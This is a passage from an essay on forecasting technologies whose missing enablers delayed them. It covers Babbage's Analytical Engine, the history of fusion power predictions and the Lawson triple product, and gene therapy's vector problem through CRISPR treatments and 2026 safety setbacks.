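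The Scheutzes built and sold difference engines in the 1850s without exceptional machining. They found few buyers, which suggests there was little demand, but their engines were also unreliable. Bromley blames the lack of arms like those in Babbage's design, which pushed every wheel exactly into position at each step so that small amounts of looseness didn't add up along a long train of gears. A dependable engine might have found more customers, though it would also have cost more.

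### The Analytical Engine remains untested

The museum's success is much weaker evidence that the Analytical Engine could have been built. Bromley estimates that the 1838 version would have stood about fifteen feet high and weighed as much as a small locomotive. By 1864 Babbage planned a store of a thousand fifty-digit numbers, which would have needed 50,000 wheels, not counting the mill. The museum's engine had 4,000 parts when it first worked, and finding the causes of its jams took months.

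The engine's size would also have caused problems. A committee that examined the drawings in 1878 worried about wear, since one main shaft would have had to drive thousands of wheels. The committee also doubted that the design was complete, and expected the engine to cost at least £10,000 and possibly three or four times as much.

Bromley is more optimistic. He concludes from Babbage's notes on the internal mechanism that someone could have built an automatic computer out of mechanical parts. But he had studied less than a tenth of the papers in detail, and he found no clear list of the instructions a user could give the machine.

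Babbage seems to have decided that the obstacle was the price of the parts. When he returned to the Analytical Engine in about 1856, he experimented with stamping and casting them under pressure, which would have been far cheaper than cutting each one. His experiments suggest a weaker version of the machining explanation, which the 1991 engine does not disprove. Victorian workshops could make parts precisely enough, but perhaps not tens of thousands of them at a price anyone would pay.

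### What Lovelace and Babbage expected

Neither Lovelace nor Babbage named a missing component. Lovelace said she had no basis for an opinion on what was holding the engines back, though she thought it might be private interests, public considerations or both. She hoped her generation would know the machines through more than "pen, ink and paper merely", and that no other country would finish them first. She answered people who doubted the machinery by pointing to the fragment of the Difference Engine, which worked as expected. She also thought the Analytical Engine would in many respects be simpler to build than the Difference Engine, which looks wrong given its size.

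Ada Lovelace's description of what such a machine could do has held up much better. She saw that it could work on anything whose relationships people could express as rules, and suggested that it might compose music.

In 1864 Babbage wrote that the Analytical Engine would exist if he lived a few more years. He died seven years later, with a small part of the mill still unfinished. In the same passage he guessed that "half a century" might pass before anyone without his papers attempted "so unpromising a task". That was a good forecast of when someone would try. In 1909, forty-five years later, Percy Ludgate, an accountant in Dublin, published his own design for an analytical machine, though he never built it. As a forecast of a working machine, half a century would have been about thirty years too early.

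His son Henry was more cautious. In *The Analytical Engine* (1888), he was sure that "a time will come when such an engine will be completed", but he gave no date, so almost nothing could have proved him wrong.

General-purpose computing arrived in the 1940s. Konrad Zuse completed a programmable machine in Berlin in 1941 using relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. The Harvard Mark I, also built from relays, followed in 1944, and ENIAC, built from about 18,000 vacuum tubes, was running by the end of 1945. ENIAC did about 5,000 additions a second, compared with the one a second Babbage had expected from his engine.

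Babbage had little influence on the builders of these machines, since nobody studied his papers in detail until 1969. Yet Bromley points out that programs on the Mark I and ENIAC could not calculate which number in the store to use next, which was also one of the Analytical Engine's main limitations. In that respect the principle had hardly advanced in a century, even though the parts had changed completely.

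Even so, the relay is only part of the explanation. Telegraph engineers were using relays by the 1840s, while Babbage was still refining his designs, but nobody connected the two. The Mark I still kept its numbers on rotating wheels, which electric clutches engaged. Demand had also changed. The US Army needed firing tables for its guns urgently enough to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on ENIAC. Babbage had also offered his government a machine for making tables, but it thought it had enough of them.

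### Why a rebuild can test a diagnosis

The museum's project was a good test of whether precision was the missing enabler because it kept precision at the Victorian level while almost everything else changed. The builders had sponsors, a firm deadline and modern tools, and they worked without Clement. If precision had been the missing enabler, the engine should still have failed. Its success ruled that out, but couldn't show which of the other differences mattered most. Failure would have been harder to interpret, since critics could have blamed the errors in the drawings or the builders' corrections.

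A forecaster in 1843 could not run this test, because building the engine was the thing in doubt. The closest substitute was a working piece, such as Clement's fragment. The Wrights similarly tested control on gliders before they had an engine. A working piece can show that a suspected obstacle is not one, but it is little evidence about obstacles that appear only at full size, such as the total cost, and no evidence about whether anyone will pay. Lovelace correctly concluded from the fragment that the machinery could work, but the first general-purpose computer was still 98 years away.

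## Fusion power: a measured gap and seventy years of dates

Since 1955, fusion researchers have had a way to measure how far they are from their goal, which Babbage lacked for his engine. By that measure, they progressed rapidly for four decades. They still repeatedly missed their predicted dates for fusion power, partly because the measure covered only the first of several things a power station needs.

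### What a fusion plasma has to do

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. Most power station designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse most easily. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must reach around 100 million degrees or more for them to collide hard enough to join. At that temperature the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei, and it would cool at once if it touched a wall. The most successful magnetic machine, the *tokamak*, uses strong magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a ring, away from the walls. Laser machines instead crush a fuel pellet so fast that the fuel burns before it flies apart.

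Matching the Sun is the wrong threshold for fusion power, much as "muscle" was for Cayley. A tokamak at Princeton had passed the temperature of the Sun's core, about 15 million degrees, by 1976. But a cubic metre of the core produces less heat than the same volume of human bodies. The Sun makes up for this with its size, which a power station cannot do.

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Britain's Harwell laboratory, worked out what a useful reactor needs by balancing the heat a plasma gains against the heat it loses. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a fifth of the energy goes to a helium nucleus, which stays in the plasma and heats it. The rest leaves with a neutron. Heaters have to make up the shortfall, and the *gain*, Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power. In a steady plasma:

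n²⟨σv⟩E/4 × (1/5 + 1/Q) = 3nT/τ

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, E is the energy of one reaction, and ⟨σv⟩ is a reaction rate that depends on temperature. The *confinement time*, τ, is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. The left side is the heating from helium nuclei and heaters together, and the right side is the leak. Rearranging gives:

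nTτ = 12T² / (⟨σv⟩E × (1/5 + 1/Q))

The left side is now the *triple product* of density, temperature and confinement time. Between about 10 and 20 kiloelectronvolts (keV, each equal to 11.6 million degrees), ⟨σv⟩ grows roughly as T², so the required triple product hardly changes. For pure, evenly heated fuel it is about 3 × 10^21 keV·s/m³ at *ignition*, when the plasma needs no external heating and Q is infinite. A gain of 10 requires two-thirds of that value and a gain of 1 requires a sixth. Real plasmas contain impurities and lose heat as radiation, so a tokamak needs roughly 10^21 keV·s/m³ at its centre for a gain of 1.

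*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) points out that the *Lawson criterion* properly consists of two conditions, one on density multiplied by confinement time and one on temperature. Density and time can be traded for each other, but neither can be traded for temperature. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories has exceeded 10^21 for density multiplied by time, but its temperature was 2.6 keV, too cold for the fuel to burn well.

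### Scientific, engineering and commercial breakeven

*Scientific breakeven* is a gain (Q) of 1. On 31 October 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.62. No tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's tables has reached a higher Q.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, passed scientific breakeven on 5 December 2022. Its lasers delivered 2.0 megajoules and the fuel pellet released 3.1, a gain of about 1.5. In April 2025 a shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.1, a gain of 4.13 and the highest that Wurzel and Hsu list. The date of ignition depends on the definition. A shot in August 2021 had already started a burn that spread through the fuel, but it returned only 0.69 of the laser energy, and the US National Academies required a gain above 1 for ignition.

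*Engineering breakeven* means that a plant generates enough electricity to run itself. Suppose a plant turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, and 40 per cent of the electricity fed to its heaters reaches the plasma. It can power those heaters only if (Q + 1) × 0.4 × 0.4 is at least 1, so Q must exceed 5, and magnets and pumps raise the figure further. NIF is much further from engineering breakeven than its gain suggests. Its lasers draw about 300 megajoules to deliver two, so it would need a gain of about 370 at the same 40 per cent conversion of heat to electricity. Its designers built it mainly for weapons research and did not aim for efficiency, and newer lasers waste far less energy.

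A plant reaches *commercial breakeven* when it earns back what it cost to build and run. Whether it does depends on the price of other electricity as well as on physics.

### Bhabha's two decades and the ZETA announcement

Early forecasters often didn't specify which breakeven they meant. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported this as useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought he was being conservative. JET released 1.7 megawatts from deuterium and tritium in November 1991, so even if he meant only controlled release, his date was 16 years too early. No fusion plant has ever supplied electricity to a grid.

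Bhabha argued that no known physics ruled fusion out and that fewer than fifteen years had passed since the first fission reactor. Fission was his only reference case, and an important difference is that Fermi's pile needed no heating and started once it was big enough, whereas a fusion plasma has to get hot and stay hot.

According to an anecdote in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, Bhabha kept to his date at the next conference. When a journalist asked how much longer fusion would take, he answered, "Twenty minus two."

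In January 1958 British physicists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, had heated deuterium to as much as 5 million degrees and was producing neutrons. The laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion caused by heat. By May his staff had found that they came instead from collisions involving a few nuclei that instabilities in the plasma had accelerated to high speed.

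Wurzel and Hsu give ZETA a temperature of about a million degrees, a confinement time of a ten-thousandth of a second and a triple product of 9 × 10^14, which is about three million times too low for ignition. If the announced temperature had been right, the triple product would still have been about 600,000 times too low. A gap that large gave no basis for a date, but the experts RAND surveyed in 1964 still predicted controlled fusion in the 1980s.

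### The 1976 plan as a conditional forecast

The US government's Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) was more careful. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave separate dates for a demonstration power station at five levels of effort, which it called Logics.

| Level of effort | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | No total | Might never be built |
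| II. Moderate growth | $16.2 billion | Early 21st century |
| III. Aggressive (reference case) | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| IV. Accelerated | $14.8 billion | Early to mid-1990s |
| V. Maximum | $20.1 billion | Around 1990 |

The slow second path would cost more in total than the fourth because it would include twelve more years of spending on laboratories and staff. The dates also depended on results, and at the reference level of funding a tokamak demonstration reactor would run in 1995 if the physics went well and in 2005 if it went badly.

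The 1998 date, often quoted as a failed fusion prediction, was a conditional forecast that depended on funding. The plan stated that funding was "finally decided by others", and they decided against it, so the forecast was never tested. By 1990 the US had spent about $11 billion on fusion since the programme began, while the 1976 estimate for the whole route to a demonstration reactor was about $36 billion, both in 1990 dollars. On the reference schedule, 57 per cent of the money due after 1977 would have been spent by then. The plan listed three large tokamaks to follow the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, and the US built none of them.

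This defence has limits. ERDA's planners wanted the money, and a date cannot be refuted if it depends on a condition that is never met. The plan also did not give the probability of each funding path, which a reader in 1976 needed. Anyone who thought the first path more likely than not could not give a median date.

The plan's forecasts can still be checked for the parts that the government funded, such as TFTR. It was due in mid-1981 and first ran in December 1982, a modest delay. Its physicists hoped to reach scientific breakeven, a gain of 1, but its best gain was 0.28. This shortfall is evidence that the plan was too optimistic about the physics, regardless of Congress's later funding decisions.

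By 1990 American planners were aiming for 2020, if annual budgets rose to about $600 million. On these official dates, the wait for fusion grew from Bhabha's 20 years to 22 in the 1976 reference case and 30 in 1990, rather than staying at the proverbial thirty.

### The triple product since 1957

The forecasts did have real progress behind them, as the best results in Wurzel and Hsu's tables show.

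| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (UK) | 9 × 10^14 |
| 1969 | T-3 (USSR) | 2 × 10^16 |
| 1976 | PLT (US) | 3 × 10^18 |
| 1984 | Alcator C (US) | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 1991 | JET (UK) | 6.1 × 10^20 |
| 1995 | TFTR (US) | 7.9 × 10^20 |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose almost 40,000-fold, doubling about every twenty months. The ignition threshold was then less than four times higher, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected a tokamak to reach it in 1998. But thirty years after TFTR set the record, no tokamak had beaten it.

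The triple product was also a less reliable measure near the end of its climb. TFTR set the record with ions above 40 keV, hotter than is useful, and the record shot had a gain of only 0.16. JET's best shot, in 1997, is the best tokamak result so far, with four times that gain, but its triple product was about 40 per cent lower.

Research continued during the pause. In 2021 and 2023 JET's operators aimed for the long pulses that a power station needs, and one shot produced a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy. But the simplest way to raise the confinement time is to build a larger tokamak, since heat takes longer to escape from a bigger plasma, and no government finished one designed to go well beyond JET.

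### One bottleneck after another

In 1976 ERDA listed 21 requirements for a demonstration reactor. Only four were plasma physics, and the rest included materials, tritium, maintenance and economics. The planners had named the later enablers, but none of these had a single measure of progress like the triple product. People outside the field tended to take a predicted date for a good plasma as a date for fusion power.

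After confinement, the next problem is materials. The neutrons carry four-fifths of the energy. They weaken the metal of the reactor wall by knocking atoms out of place, and they also make it radioactive. To find out which metals last, engineers need to expose samples to intense fusion neutrons for years, and the obvious source of such neutrons is a fusion reactor. The 1976 plan set aside $500 million for a reactor to test components and materials, with construction to start in 1982, but the US never built it.

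Tritium is also scarce, with almost none in nature, because half of any stock decays in about twelve years. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. It would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which releases tritium when neutrons hit it. Each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and frees one neutron, and some neutrons always escape, so the lining must also contain a material that multiplies them. Every tritium nucleus burned has to lead to more than one new one, a condition similar to Fermi's in 1942. No fusion machine has yet done this. Britain's LIBRTI programme is working on it, and the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems joined in July 2026, according to its *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026).

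Making a fusion machine bigger improves confinement but also makes it more expensive. Stronger magnets allow a smaller machine, as Wurzel and Hsu's projections for two planned tokamaks illustrate. ITER, an international project in France, and SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, are both designed to reach 20 keV. ITER would hold its heat for 3.7 seconds. SPARC would hold it for only 0.77 seconds, but at four times the density, so their triple products are close, at 7.4 × 10^21 and about 6.2 × 10^21. SPARC can be far smaller because its magnets use a superconductor that manufacturers could not supply in quantity when ITER's designers settled their plans.

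A programme with enough money can develop magnets and plasma physics side by side, but it can't fully test wall materials or tritium breeding until it has a plasma that burns for a long time. A delay in confinement therefore delays these later steps, and a forecast that allows no time for them will be too early even if its date for the plasma is right.

### Schedules in late 2026

ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and expected a first plasma ten years later. Under the schedule adopted in 2024, research begins in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. ITER aims for a gain of 10 but will not generate electricity.

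SPARC's builders first aimed for net fusion energy by 2025, and Wurzel and Hsu give the date as 2027. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building SPARC, raised another $1 billion in July 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). In August, Shankland predicted on the company's blog that SPARC would be the next machine after NIF to pass a gain of 1 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*).

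Helion Energy, in Washington State, made the earliest commercial promise when it signed a contract to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Nearly all its rivals were aiming for the 2030s at the earliest. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had since removed from its website the prediction that its Orion plant would produce electricity by 2028. On the site, Helion now promises "initial operations" that year without defining the term, and a company executive has said that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030.

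Helion also lowered the target for its prototype, Polaris. In 2021 it expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It now aims to demonstrate some electricity from fusion, which is much easier. Helion said that "net electricity" was poorly defined, although the term is common in the industry and has a plain meaning.

Two plasma physicists published criticisms of the design in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner disputed the assumption that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons. Helion replies that it can recover electricity more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. Both sides' claims are hard to check because Helion publishes less than its competitors.

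Fusion projects have nonetheless continued to receive money and permits. *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Washington State granted Orion two licences, one for radioactive materials and one for air emissions. *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that investors added $35 million in September to a Helion round announced in June. A licence shows that a regulator considers a plant safe enough to build, but it is not evidence that the plant will work.

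### Was it money or difficulty?

One explanation for fusion's delay is a lack of money. US planners warned in their 1976 fusion plan that steady, low spending might never produce a reactor, and the US then spent far less than the plan's reference path required. In 1986 the government finished a large magnetic machine at Livermore, California, and closed it before it had run an experiment. The tokamak record stopped rising after governments stopped finishing bigger tokamaks, as we would expect if money were the constraint. Interest in fusion also rose with oil prices in the 1970s and fell with them in the 1980s.

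The argument that fusion is late because it is difficult rests on the machines that were funded. The clearest example is NIF, where Livermore planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. A year later, the best shots returned about one per cent of the laser energy. NIF reached ignition ten years late, although its laser was finished and running the whole time. TFTR fell well short of breakeven, and ITER's schedule has slipped by decades since its members committed to funding it.

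The physics has also lagged behind the engineering. In 1982 German researchers discovered that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating passes a certain power. Designers have relied on this effect ever since, but until 2026 they had to estimate the power needed from past experiments. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a group in Lausanne has published a model that reliably predicts it. Since designers could use the effect without a good theory of it, the gap in understanding did not necessarily delay them.

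Low funding probably explains why nobody followed JET with a larger tokamak for so long, and technical difficulty explains why the machines that governments did build were finished late or missed their targets. With full funding, the plan's pessimistic date of 2005 would have been a better guess than 1998, though even 2005 assumed no serious problems with materials or tritium. More money would at least have let researchers find those problems sooner.

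Private companies now provide a rough test of the funding explanation. Helion has raised $1.5 billion since 2013 and still missed its 2024 target, which suggests that money was not its main constraint. SPARC will be a better test because it uses the well-studied tokamak design and its builder has plenty of capital. If it exceeds a gain of 1 close to 2027, the long pause will seem more likely to have come from a lack of money and good magnets than from a limit of the physics.

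## Gene therapy: a delivery problem with no trend to follow

Unlike fusion researchers, who could plot how far they were from a working plasma, gene therapists had no graph of their progress, although they had named their missing enabler just as clearly. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as instructions for making a protein, and a fault in a single gene can leave a person without a protein they need. The principle of gene therapy is to supply a working copy. Biologists could state this principle by the early 1970s, when they knew of some 1,500 genetic diseases, but they had no safe way to get the copy into a patient's cells.

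### What a vector has to do

Researchers call the delivery vehicle a *vector*. Most vectors are viruses, because viruses naturally enter cells and get genes working there. Researchers replace the genes that let the virus multiply with the therapeutic gene. They can then give the vector to the patient directly, or remove some of the patient's cells, treat them in a laboratory and put them back.

A good vector has to reach enough of the right cells without provoking a dangerous immune reaction. The new gene has to keep working, ideally for life. If it joins the cell's own DNA, it must not damage anything there.

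In dividing cells, it is hard to make a gene therapy both lasting and safe. A gene that floats free in the nucleus usually isn't copied when the cell divides, so the average number of copies per cell halves with each division and falls to about a thousandth after ten. In blood, where cells divide constantly, the gene has to join a chromosome to last. But a vector that inserts at random may land beside a gene that controls growth and switch it on. If that happened once in a million insertions, a patient who got back ten million treated cells with one insertion each would have about ten dangerous cells, and a cancer can start from a single cell.

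| Vector | Cells it reaches | Immune reaction | How long the gene lasts | Joins chromosomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retroviral | Dividing cells only | Usually slight, as doctors mostly treat cells outside the body | Permanently | Yes, in unpredictable places |
| Adenoviral | Most types | Severe at high doses | Often weeks or months | Rarely |
| Adeno-associated (AAV) | Many non-dividing types | Mild at low doses, dangerous at very high ones | Years, in cells that don't divide | Rarely, but sometimes |
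| Lentiviral | Dividing and many non-dividing types | Usually slight, as with retroviral vectors | Permanently | Yes, in unpredictable places |

The effect of genes delivered by adenovirus fades partly because the immune system kills the cells that carry them. AAV provokes a milder immune response, but it can carry only about 4,700 letters of DNA, and most patients develop antibodies that rule out a second dose. Lentiviral vectors, a kind of retroviral vector developed from HIV, can deliver genes to cells that aren't dividing as well as dividing ones.

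### Forecasts from 1972 to 1995

In *Gene therapy for human genetic disease?* (1972), Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin thought gene therapy might one day help with some diseases, but they gave no date and opposed any further attempts on patients for the foreseeable future. They foresaw much of what later went wrong, including trouble reaching the right tissue, immune reactions to the new protein and the risk that inserted DNA would upset the cell's own controls. They also wanted long-term animal studies to check for cancer.

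They wrote "further" because an American researcher, Stanfield Rogers, had already used a rabbit virus to infect German girls who lacked an enzyme, hoping the virus would supply the missing gene. Friedmann and Roblin pointed out that the virus probably only stimulated a cell's own gene for the enzyme, which would not help children whose gene was faulty. In 1980 Martin Cline tried to add a haemoglobin gene to the bone marrow of two patients with an inherited blood disorder. Neither attempt had any effect on the patients, according to the National Academies Press' *Human Gene Therapy*.

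Retroviral vectors soon made the idea look practical. In *Prospects for human gene therapy* (1984), W. French Anderson of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) described using them to put working genes into mouse bone marrow, and expected the method to at least partly correct a number of human disorders. By the end of the decade, gene therapy was expected to treat single-gene diseases in less than ten years, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*. The experts RAND surveyed in 1964 had been slightly less hopeful, expecting the correction of hereditary defects around 2000.

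On 14 September 1990 Anderson's team carried out the first approved treatment, on four-year-old Ashanti da Silva. She lacked the enzyme adenosine deaminase, which her immune system needed to work properly. The team took out some of her white blood cells, added the gene with a retroviral vector and returned them. Anderson had told Time that this was the first step towards "what will probably be a medical revolution" and that it would help millions. A year later the Daily Telegraph (1991) wrote that gene therapy's potential made heart transplants look "almost trivial". In 1995 Anderson told a conference that his patient was "doing beautifully" (BioWorld, 1995).

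She was well, but nobody could tell how much the new genes had helped, because she was also receiving the missing enzyme as a drug. That December a panel appointed by the NIH's director raised this problem and many others. Its *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) counted 597 people in gene transfer experiments and found no clear proof that any treatment had worked.

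The panel put much of the blame on the vectors, none of which was fully satisfactory. Retroviral vectors got genes into a substantial share of blood-forming stem cells in mice, but into 10 per cent or fewer in humans, other primates and dogs. Even when the genes arrived, they often stopped working, for reasons nobody understood. Researchers had not yet permanently corrected a genetic disease by treating body cells, even in an animal.

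Orkin and Motulsky also complained that researchers and their sponsors had oversold the field. Brown reported in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* that companies disliked the report's tone. The panel still thought gene therapy's long-term potential was extraordinary. It saw no sign that a shortage of money was holding back treatment, so gene therapy researchers could not blame their delays on funding, as fusion researchers could. Its only statement on timing was that "we cannot predict when" patients would benefit.

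The panel's general diagnosis was right, but its judgments about individual vectors were less reliable. It listed the ability to insert at one specific site as a major perceived strength of AAV, while warning that only the natural virus had shown it. AAV vectors turned out to lack this ability but succeeded anyway, mostly by staying outside the chromosomes of cells that don't divide. HIV wasn't on the panel's list of candidate vectors, but within months researchers at the Salk Institute had used a disabled form of it to put a gene into resting brain cells in rats.

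### Deaths, leukaemias and the first approvals

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with diet and drugs. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused an adenoviral vector into the artery that supplied his liver, and four days later he died of a massive immune reaction. The 1995 panel had already recorded severe inflammation in cystic fibrosis patients after high doses of adenovirus and noted that researchers had underestimated it. According to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, Anderson was still calling the field "the fourth medical revolution" in Newsweek in January 1999.

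A few months later, doctors in Paris reported the first convincing success. They had treated children with SCID-X1, a disease in which immune cells lack a gene they need to grow. Their retroviral vector reached only some of the stem cells, but the corrected cells multiplied and the others did not, so a small number was enough and the treatment worked without much improvement in delivery.

From 2002, some of these children developed leukaemia. In several, the vector had inserted itself near *LMO2*, a gene that can drive cells to multiply, and switched it on. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* reports five cases, followed by a sixth fifteen years later. In 1995, Orkin and Motulsky had described leukaemia from retroviral insertion as a theoretical risk.

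*Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy* partly blames the death and the leukaemias on inexperience and overoptimism about safety, and says that funding and company support then fell. Rosenberg argued that an invention raises demand for whatever it lacks. In gene therapy, however, failures caused by poor vectors reduced funding for better ones. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* notes that the number of clinical trials worldwide did not rise steadily between 1999 and 2015.

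In 2012 European regulators approved their first gene therapy, an AAV treatment for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Its maker let the licence lapse five years later because hardly anyone had bought the treatment. The first US approval came in August 2017, and two more followed by the end of the year (Kaemmerer 2018, *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?*). The first was a cancer treatment made from a patient's own modified immune cells. Luxturna, approved in December, was the first in the US for an inherited disease. A surgeon injects an AAV vector under the retina of people losing their sight because of faults in one gene. The eye is about the easiest target in the body because it is small and partly sheltered from the immune system, and the cells that need the gene do not divide.

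So gene therapy missed the date forecast in the late 1980s by about two years if the Paris trial counts as its arrival, and by nearly twenty if Luxturna does.

### CRISPR, a route nobody had named

In 1987 Japanese researchers found repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium and could not explain them. Bacteria turned out to use such sequences, now called CRISPR, to recognise and cut up invading viruses. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that a short piece of RNA, which labs can make to order, would direct the bacterial enzyme that cuts DNA to a matching stretch of it. Within months other groups had the method working in human cells.

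Gene therapists in the 1990s wanted to repair a faulty gene in place, but could not do it in patients. The new methods the 1995 panel hoped for included artificial chromosomes and ways of blocking a faulty gene's messenger RNA, but nothing resembling CRISPR. Gene therapists had no idea what would make such repair possible, even though the DNA repeats that CRISPR is named after had been in the scientific literature for eight years.

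British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment to be approved, for sickle cell disease in late 2023. The disease comes from a fault in adult haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Orkin and Motulsky had expected that treating it would require an added gene under very precise control. Casgevy works without adding a gene. It cuts a DNA switch so that red blood cells go back to making the fetal form of haemoglobin, which people normally stop making in infancy and which already has its own controls. The treatment depended on biology as well as on CRISPR, since Orkin and his colleagues discovered only in 2008 that BCL11A, the protein this switch controls, keeps fetal haemoglobin turned off. The panel Orkin led had urged more research of that kind.

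Casgevy avoids the delivery problem by having technicians edit the patient's stem cells outside the body, using an electric pulse to open the cell membranes. Before getting the edited cells back, the patient needs strong chemotherapy to clear out the old bone marrow.

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia edited the genes of a baby, KJ Muldoon, inside his body. He had a severe liver disorder from the same family as Gelsinger's. In about six months the team designed a *base editor*, a modified CRISPR tool that changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, to fix his particular mutation. They packed the instructions for it into tiny fatty particles, which the liver takes up from the blood. Because the particles don't provoke the lasting immunity that a virus does, the doctors could give him three doses. Afterward he could eat more protein and take less medicine, but he was only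 one patient, and nobody knows how he would have fared without the treatment.

### Successes and setbacks in 2026

CRISPR did not bring a general way to reach the body's tissues. The fatty particles go mainly to the liver, and the gene for the usual cutting enzyme nearly fills an AAV vector by itself. BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* lists two successes that fit this pattern. Intellia's CRISPR drug for a rare swelling disorder, which acts in the liver, succeeded in a late-stage trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Regeneron's hearing-loss gene therapy, which goes into the inner ear.

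Muscle is much harder to treat because there is so much of it. Luxturna delivers 150 billion copies of its gene to each eye. Elevidys, an AAV treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne, uses 133 trillion per kilogram, so a 50-kilogram boy receives more than 40,000 times as many copies as an eye does. Fierce Pharma's *FDA investigates patient deaths after treatment with Sarepta's Duchenne gene therapy Elevidys* reports that two teenage boys died in 2025 after their livers failed within two months of treatment.

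Cancer has also become a concern again, this time with AAV. Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019, treats babies with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma* (Gardner, 2026) reported cancer in nine recipients. In two of them, tumour tests found vector DNA inserted in or next to *GLI1*, a gene that can cause cancer when overactive (Newsroom America, *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy*, 2026). The FDA also knows of similar insertions in two other AAV programmes. It still judges that Zolgensma's benefits outweigh its risks, which seems reasonable for a disease whose worst form usually kills untreated children before the age of two.

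The FDA had already halted another AAV trial in August. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) described masses on the spines of five patients who had received a treatment for Hunter syndrome, an inherited metabolic disease.

A treatment can also disappoint without harming anyone. Taylor (2026) reported in *uniQure stock crashes as Huntington's gene therapy data weaken* that after 48 months, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, which destroys brain cells, had not significantly slowed the illness. Results on a secondary measure still looked strong, and analysts still hoped regulators would approve the therapy.

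### Why no single number could date the solution

A gene therapy vector that reaches every cell is still useless if it kills the patient. Progress in gene therapy therefore can't be summarised by multiplying its requirements into one number, as it can in fusion, where a denser plasma can make up for a shorter confinement time.

The threshold also differs between diseases. The children in Paris needed only a few corrected stem cells. For haemophilia, almost any cells will do if they release the clotting protein into the blood. For cystic fibrosis, the 1995 panel did not know which lung cells needed the gene, or how many, so a forecaster would not have known what to measure.

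Safety was the hardest part to measure in advance. If a treatment gives each patient a risk *p* of cancer, the chance that none of *n* patients gets it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even when *p* is 26 per cent, there is about a 5 per cent chance that none of ten patients gets cancer. A trial of ten with no cancers can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about 26 per cent. Ruling out a risk of 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 patients, and ruling out one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Several thousand children have received Zolgensma, and the two confirmed cases of cancer among them would have been almost impossible to foresee from trials with a few dozen patients.

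Even with enough patients, researchers would not have learned quickly whether a vector was safe. pharmaphorum's *FDA probing cancer cases with Bluebird's CALD gene therapy* reports blood cancers diagnosed between 14 and 92 months after treatment with Skysona, which uses a lentiviral vector. With a delay of 92 months, a researcher who improved a vector in 1996 might have had to wait until 2004 to find out whether it was safe.

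Counts of protocols and trials were misleading. US reviewers had approved 113 gene therapy protocols by June 1995, and extrapolating that growth would have suggested that success was close, just before the panel found no proof of any success. After 1999 the number of trials stopped growing steadily, even though vectors were improving. Counting scientific papers is no more reliable. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* calls the running total of publications a rather crude measure of progress. According to *Translational Science by Public Biotechnology Companies in the IPO “Class of 2000”*, most theories of how technologies mature come from fields such as computing, where capability is easy to measure.

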